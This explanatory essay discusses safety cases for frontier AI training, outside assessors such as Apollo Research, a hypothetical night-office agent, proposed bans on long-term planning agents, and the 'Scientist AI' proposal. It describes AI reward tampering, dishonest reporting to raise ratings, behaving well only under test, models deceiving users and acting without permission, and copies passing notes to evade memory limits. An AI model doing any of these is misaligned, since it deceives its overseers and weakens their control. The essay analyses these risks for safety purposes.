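OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that "structured safety documentation" should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration. It doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. The guidelines cover only this stage of training, not the use of the finished model, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

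The guidelines also set out who checks the safety case. According to 卜's Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague outside the training team looks for weaknesses in it and writes a dissent, and the team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability, OpenAI is supposed to have a plan ready for pausing every affected run.

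By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before it goes to customers. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring because it is less certain how the model will behave.

The reviewers with a veto all work for the company whose model they are judging. OpenAI has also signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes this but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. Apollo will assess four claims about whether models could covertly work against their developers:

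1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it while employees were using them.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These four claims depend on one another. If monitors can't detect the reasoning behind subversion, a record without any detected attempts is weak evidence that there were none. Apollo therefore can't score them separately and add up the results.

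### An invented decision

Suppose the makers of the office robot also sell a model that runs an office at night. It directs the cleaning robots, orders supplies and writes a report, which the office manager reads in the morning and rates out of 10. The company uses these ratings as the reward for further training. The model starts each eight-hour night with no memory of earlier ones. The company is considering a successor whose long-term memory could let it learn which carpets stain and which suppliers deliver late.

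Before training the successor, the engineers can ask what it would do with a memory if it aimed for high ratings. It might find a way to alter the stored ratings, or learn which reports please the manager, whether or not they are true. Suppose that learning this takes 20 working hours. The present model forgets everything after at most eight hours, but its successor could learn it over three nights. The present model's honest record is therefore poor evidence about whether the successor would be honest. The engineers don't know that the successor will aim for ratings at all, but they have good reason to check.

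They write three claims that the top claim depends on.

| Claim | What prediction adds | What verification adds | What tests add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: the model cannot alter its stored ratings | A reason to include the claim | A proof that the access rules prevent it | Attackers may find a route the proof left out |
| Mistakes: fewer than 1 night in 1,000 includes a costly mistake | Little | A limit on the damage, such as a proof that no order can exceed £200 | An upper bound on the rate, if test nights resemble real ones |
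| Honesty: the model reports truthfully even when a lie would raise its rating and nobody would notice | A reason to doubt the claim | Nothing, because access rules don't determine whether a report is true | Examples of lies, but no bound on their rate if the model can recognise tests |

The engineers can finish the proof about ratings before training starts, because it concerns the software around the model and not the model's weights. This timing matters because the model will earn ratings throughout training. The proof still assumes the engineers have described every route to the ratings. If the manager keeps her password in a file the model is allowed to read, the model could log in as her without breaking any access rule.

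For the claim about mistakes, the 3/n bound requires 3,000 test nights without a costly mistake. The successor's memory makes those nights harder to arrange. No copy has worked for six months, so the engineers have no real six-month memories to test with. Suppose they write 30 artificial ones and run 100 nights from each. If mistakes depend mainly on what the model remembers, the 3,000 nights count as only 30 independent tests, and nearly 10% of possible memories could still lead to a costly mistake.

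None of the three approaches supports the claim about honesty, so the top claim is unsupported, however good the evidence for the other two claims. The engineers could keep looking for evidence of honesty or change the system so that its safety depends less on honesty.

Bloomfield and Rushby's strategy would add a guard. Simple sensors could measure the dirt on the floors and the weight of the supplies, and a short program could warn the manager when the report doesn't match their readings. The case then needs only the weaker claim that she would find out about false reports on floors and supplies. The sensors wouldn't reveal a lie about why the model had stopped using a supplier.

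The engineers could also erase the memory every two nights. The model would then have at most 16 hours to learn what pleases the manager, when it needs 20. This depends on the estimate of 20 hours, and a quicker learner might need only 10. It also fails if copies in different offices can leave one another notes, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident did. So the engineers would have to prove that the access rules leave the copies no shared storage. (Clymer and colleagues make interactions between parts of a system a separate step in their method, after the risks from each part alone.)

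On this evidence, the company could reasonably train the successor behind the verified access rules and release it with sensors and a two-night memory, but it couldn't justify six months of memory. Training a smaller version first would also be sensible. In August 2026, OpenAI similarly held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026).

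Tests could still overturn the plan. OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found it more deceptive than its predecessor. Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also carried on with tasks without asking permission. The tests caught the deception because the model lied where people were checking, but a successor that lied only when nobody could check would have passed them.

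### Deciding not to build a class of agent

The invented company kept the successor but removed most of its memory. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a policy article in *Science*, propose that developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents in any version. These agents choose plans by how well the plans serve a goal over a long period. The reason for the proposal is that such agents have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, whether or not reinforcement learning produced them.

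Cohen and colleagues argue for a ban rather than strict testing because tests probably wouldn't reveal the danger. To find out whether an agent would escape human control if it could, testers have to give it either a real opportunity or a fake one. A real opportunity is dangerous because the agent may take it, and a fake one is uninformative if the agent can tell that it is fake and behaves well until a real one comes along. They want governance to address the prospect of AI systems "that cannot be safely tested".

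Events in 2026 give some support to both halves of this argument. GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about METR's test environment, and agents in a routine AISI evaluation took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. But ordinary tests and monitoring caught Sol cheating and GPT-6.1 Astra deceiving users, so these models were evidently not yet capable or consistent enough to hide everything that mattered. The argument applies to agents above some unknown level of ability.

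The main objection is that regulators wouldn't know where to draw the line. Planning ahead is a matter of degree, and it is what makes an agent useful. A ban on every system able to plan a week ahead would cover a lot of harmless software.

Cohen and colleagues propose acting earlier, with stringent controls on the resources needed to build such agents and mandatory reporting. A regulator can count chips and computation before an agent exists, which avoids having to test it. However, computation is only a rough guide to what an agent will be like. A developer could use the same amount to train a model that predicts the weather or one that plans a company's business for the next ten years. A regulator would need to know the purpose of the training as well as its size, and reporting could help if developers report honestly.

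OpenAI has since proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold, and the first would focus on whether they can reliably monitor what a model does. This would allow development to continue, whereas Cohen and colleagues would forbid it.

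OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity equals e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 2.38 gives a perplexity of about 11. A model with that perplexity is on average as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among 11 equally likely ones. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

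Perplexity would be a particularly poor way to identify long-term planners. If the company in the example gave its current model a memory without retraining it, the model could then carry out plans that take months, but its perplexity would not change. OpenAI also proposes using other evaluations, which would have to detect this new ability.

### Building a different class of system

Instead of stopping, developers could build a system to which the worrying results don't apply. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One of its two parts would generate theories that could explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions.

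The night report shows how a Scientist AI differs from an ordinary language model. A model that imitates people may learn to write "the floors are clean" because people write such things in reports. A Scientist AI would try to explain why the sentence was written. The floors may be clean, or the writer may have wanted a good rating. The AI would give each explanation a probability and use these probabilities to estimate how clean the floors are. It could model a dishonest writer without having any reason to be dishonest itself.

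Even a system that only predicts can affect the world, because people act on its predictions. For example, a forecast that a candidate will lose an election may cause her to lose by keeping her supporters at home. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no influence. They also suggest keeping its training objective independent of real-world events, so that it couldn't score better by changing them.

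They claim that such a system would become safer with more computing power. Its training objective would have a single best solution, the correct probabilities given the data, and more computation should bring the system closer to it. If they are right, the system would differ from the agent in Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument, which is more likely to tamper with its reward as it becomes more capable. But this is still a research plan, and nobody has yet built such a system at this scale. Developers would still have to show that a trained network had come close to the ideal solution, just as they now have to find out whether a trained model behaves like a reward maximiser.

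The main objection is that people would turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly acting on its answers, as Hatfield-Dodds warned about AI that only gives advice. People would be using the system's abilities to pursue their own goals.

Bengio and colleagues reply that many of the benefits people want from agents don't require agents. In science, for instance, a system could use its probabilities to work out which experiment would be most informative, and people could then carry it out. They add that if society builds powerful agents anyway, a Scientist AI could act as a guardrail by estimating the probability that each action an agent proposes would cause harm, and blocking the action if that probability was too high. Another copy could check the Scientist AI's answers and withhold any that would influence the world in unacceptable ways.

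A guardrail like this would be more flexible than a shield, because nobody would have to write out in advance how the environment works. But it would give a weaker guarantee, since its estimates could be wrong. Even with perfect estimates, the limit on each action's risk would have to depend on how often the agent acts. If the guardrail allows any action with at most a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm, an agent that takes a million actions a day could still cause serious harm once a day on average.

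These replies are good for a developer who wants to be careful. They don't address someone who obtains a copy and runs it in a loop without the guardrail, and Bengio and colleagues themselves expect that some people may deliberately deploy dangerous systems. Preventing that would require controls on who can run the most capable models and for what purpose, much like the restrictions Cohen and colleagues propose for long-term planning agents.
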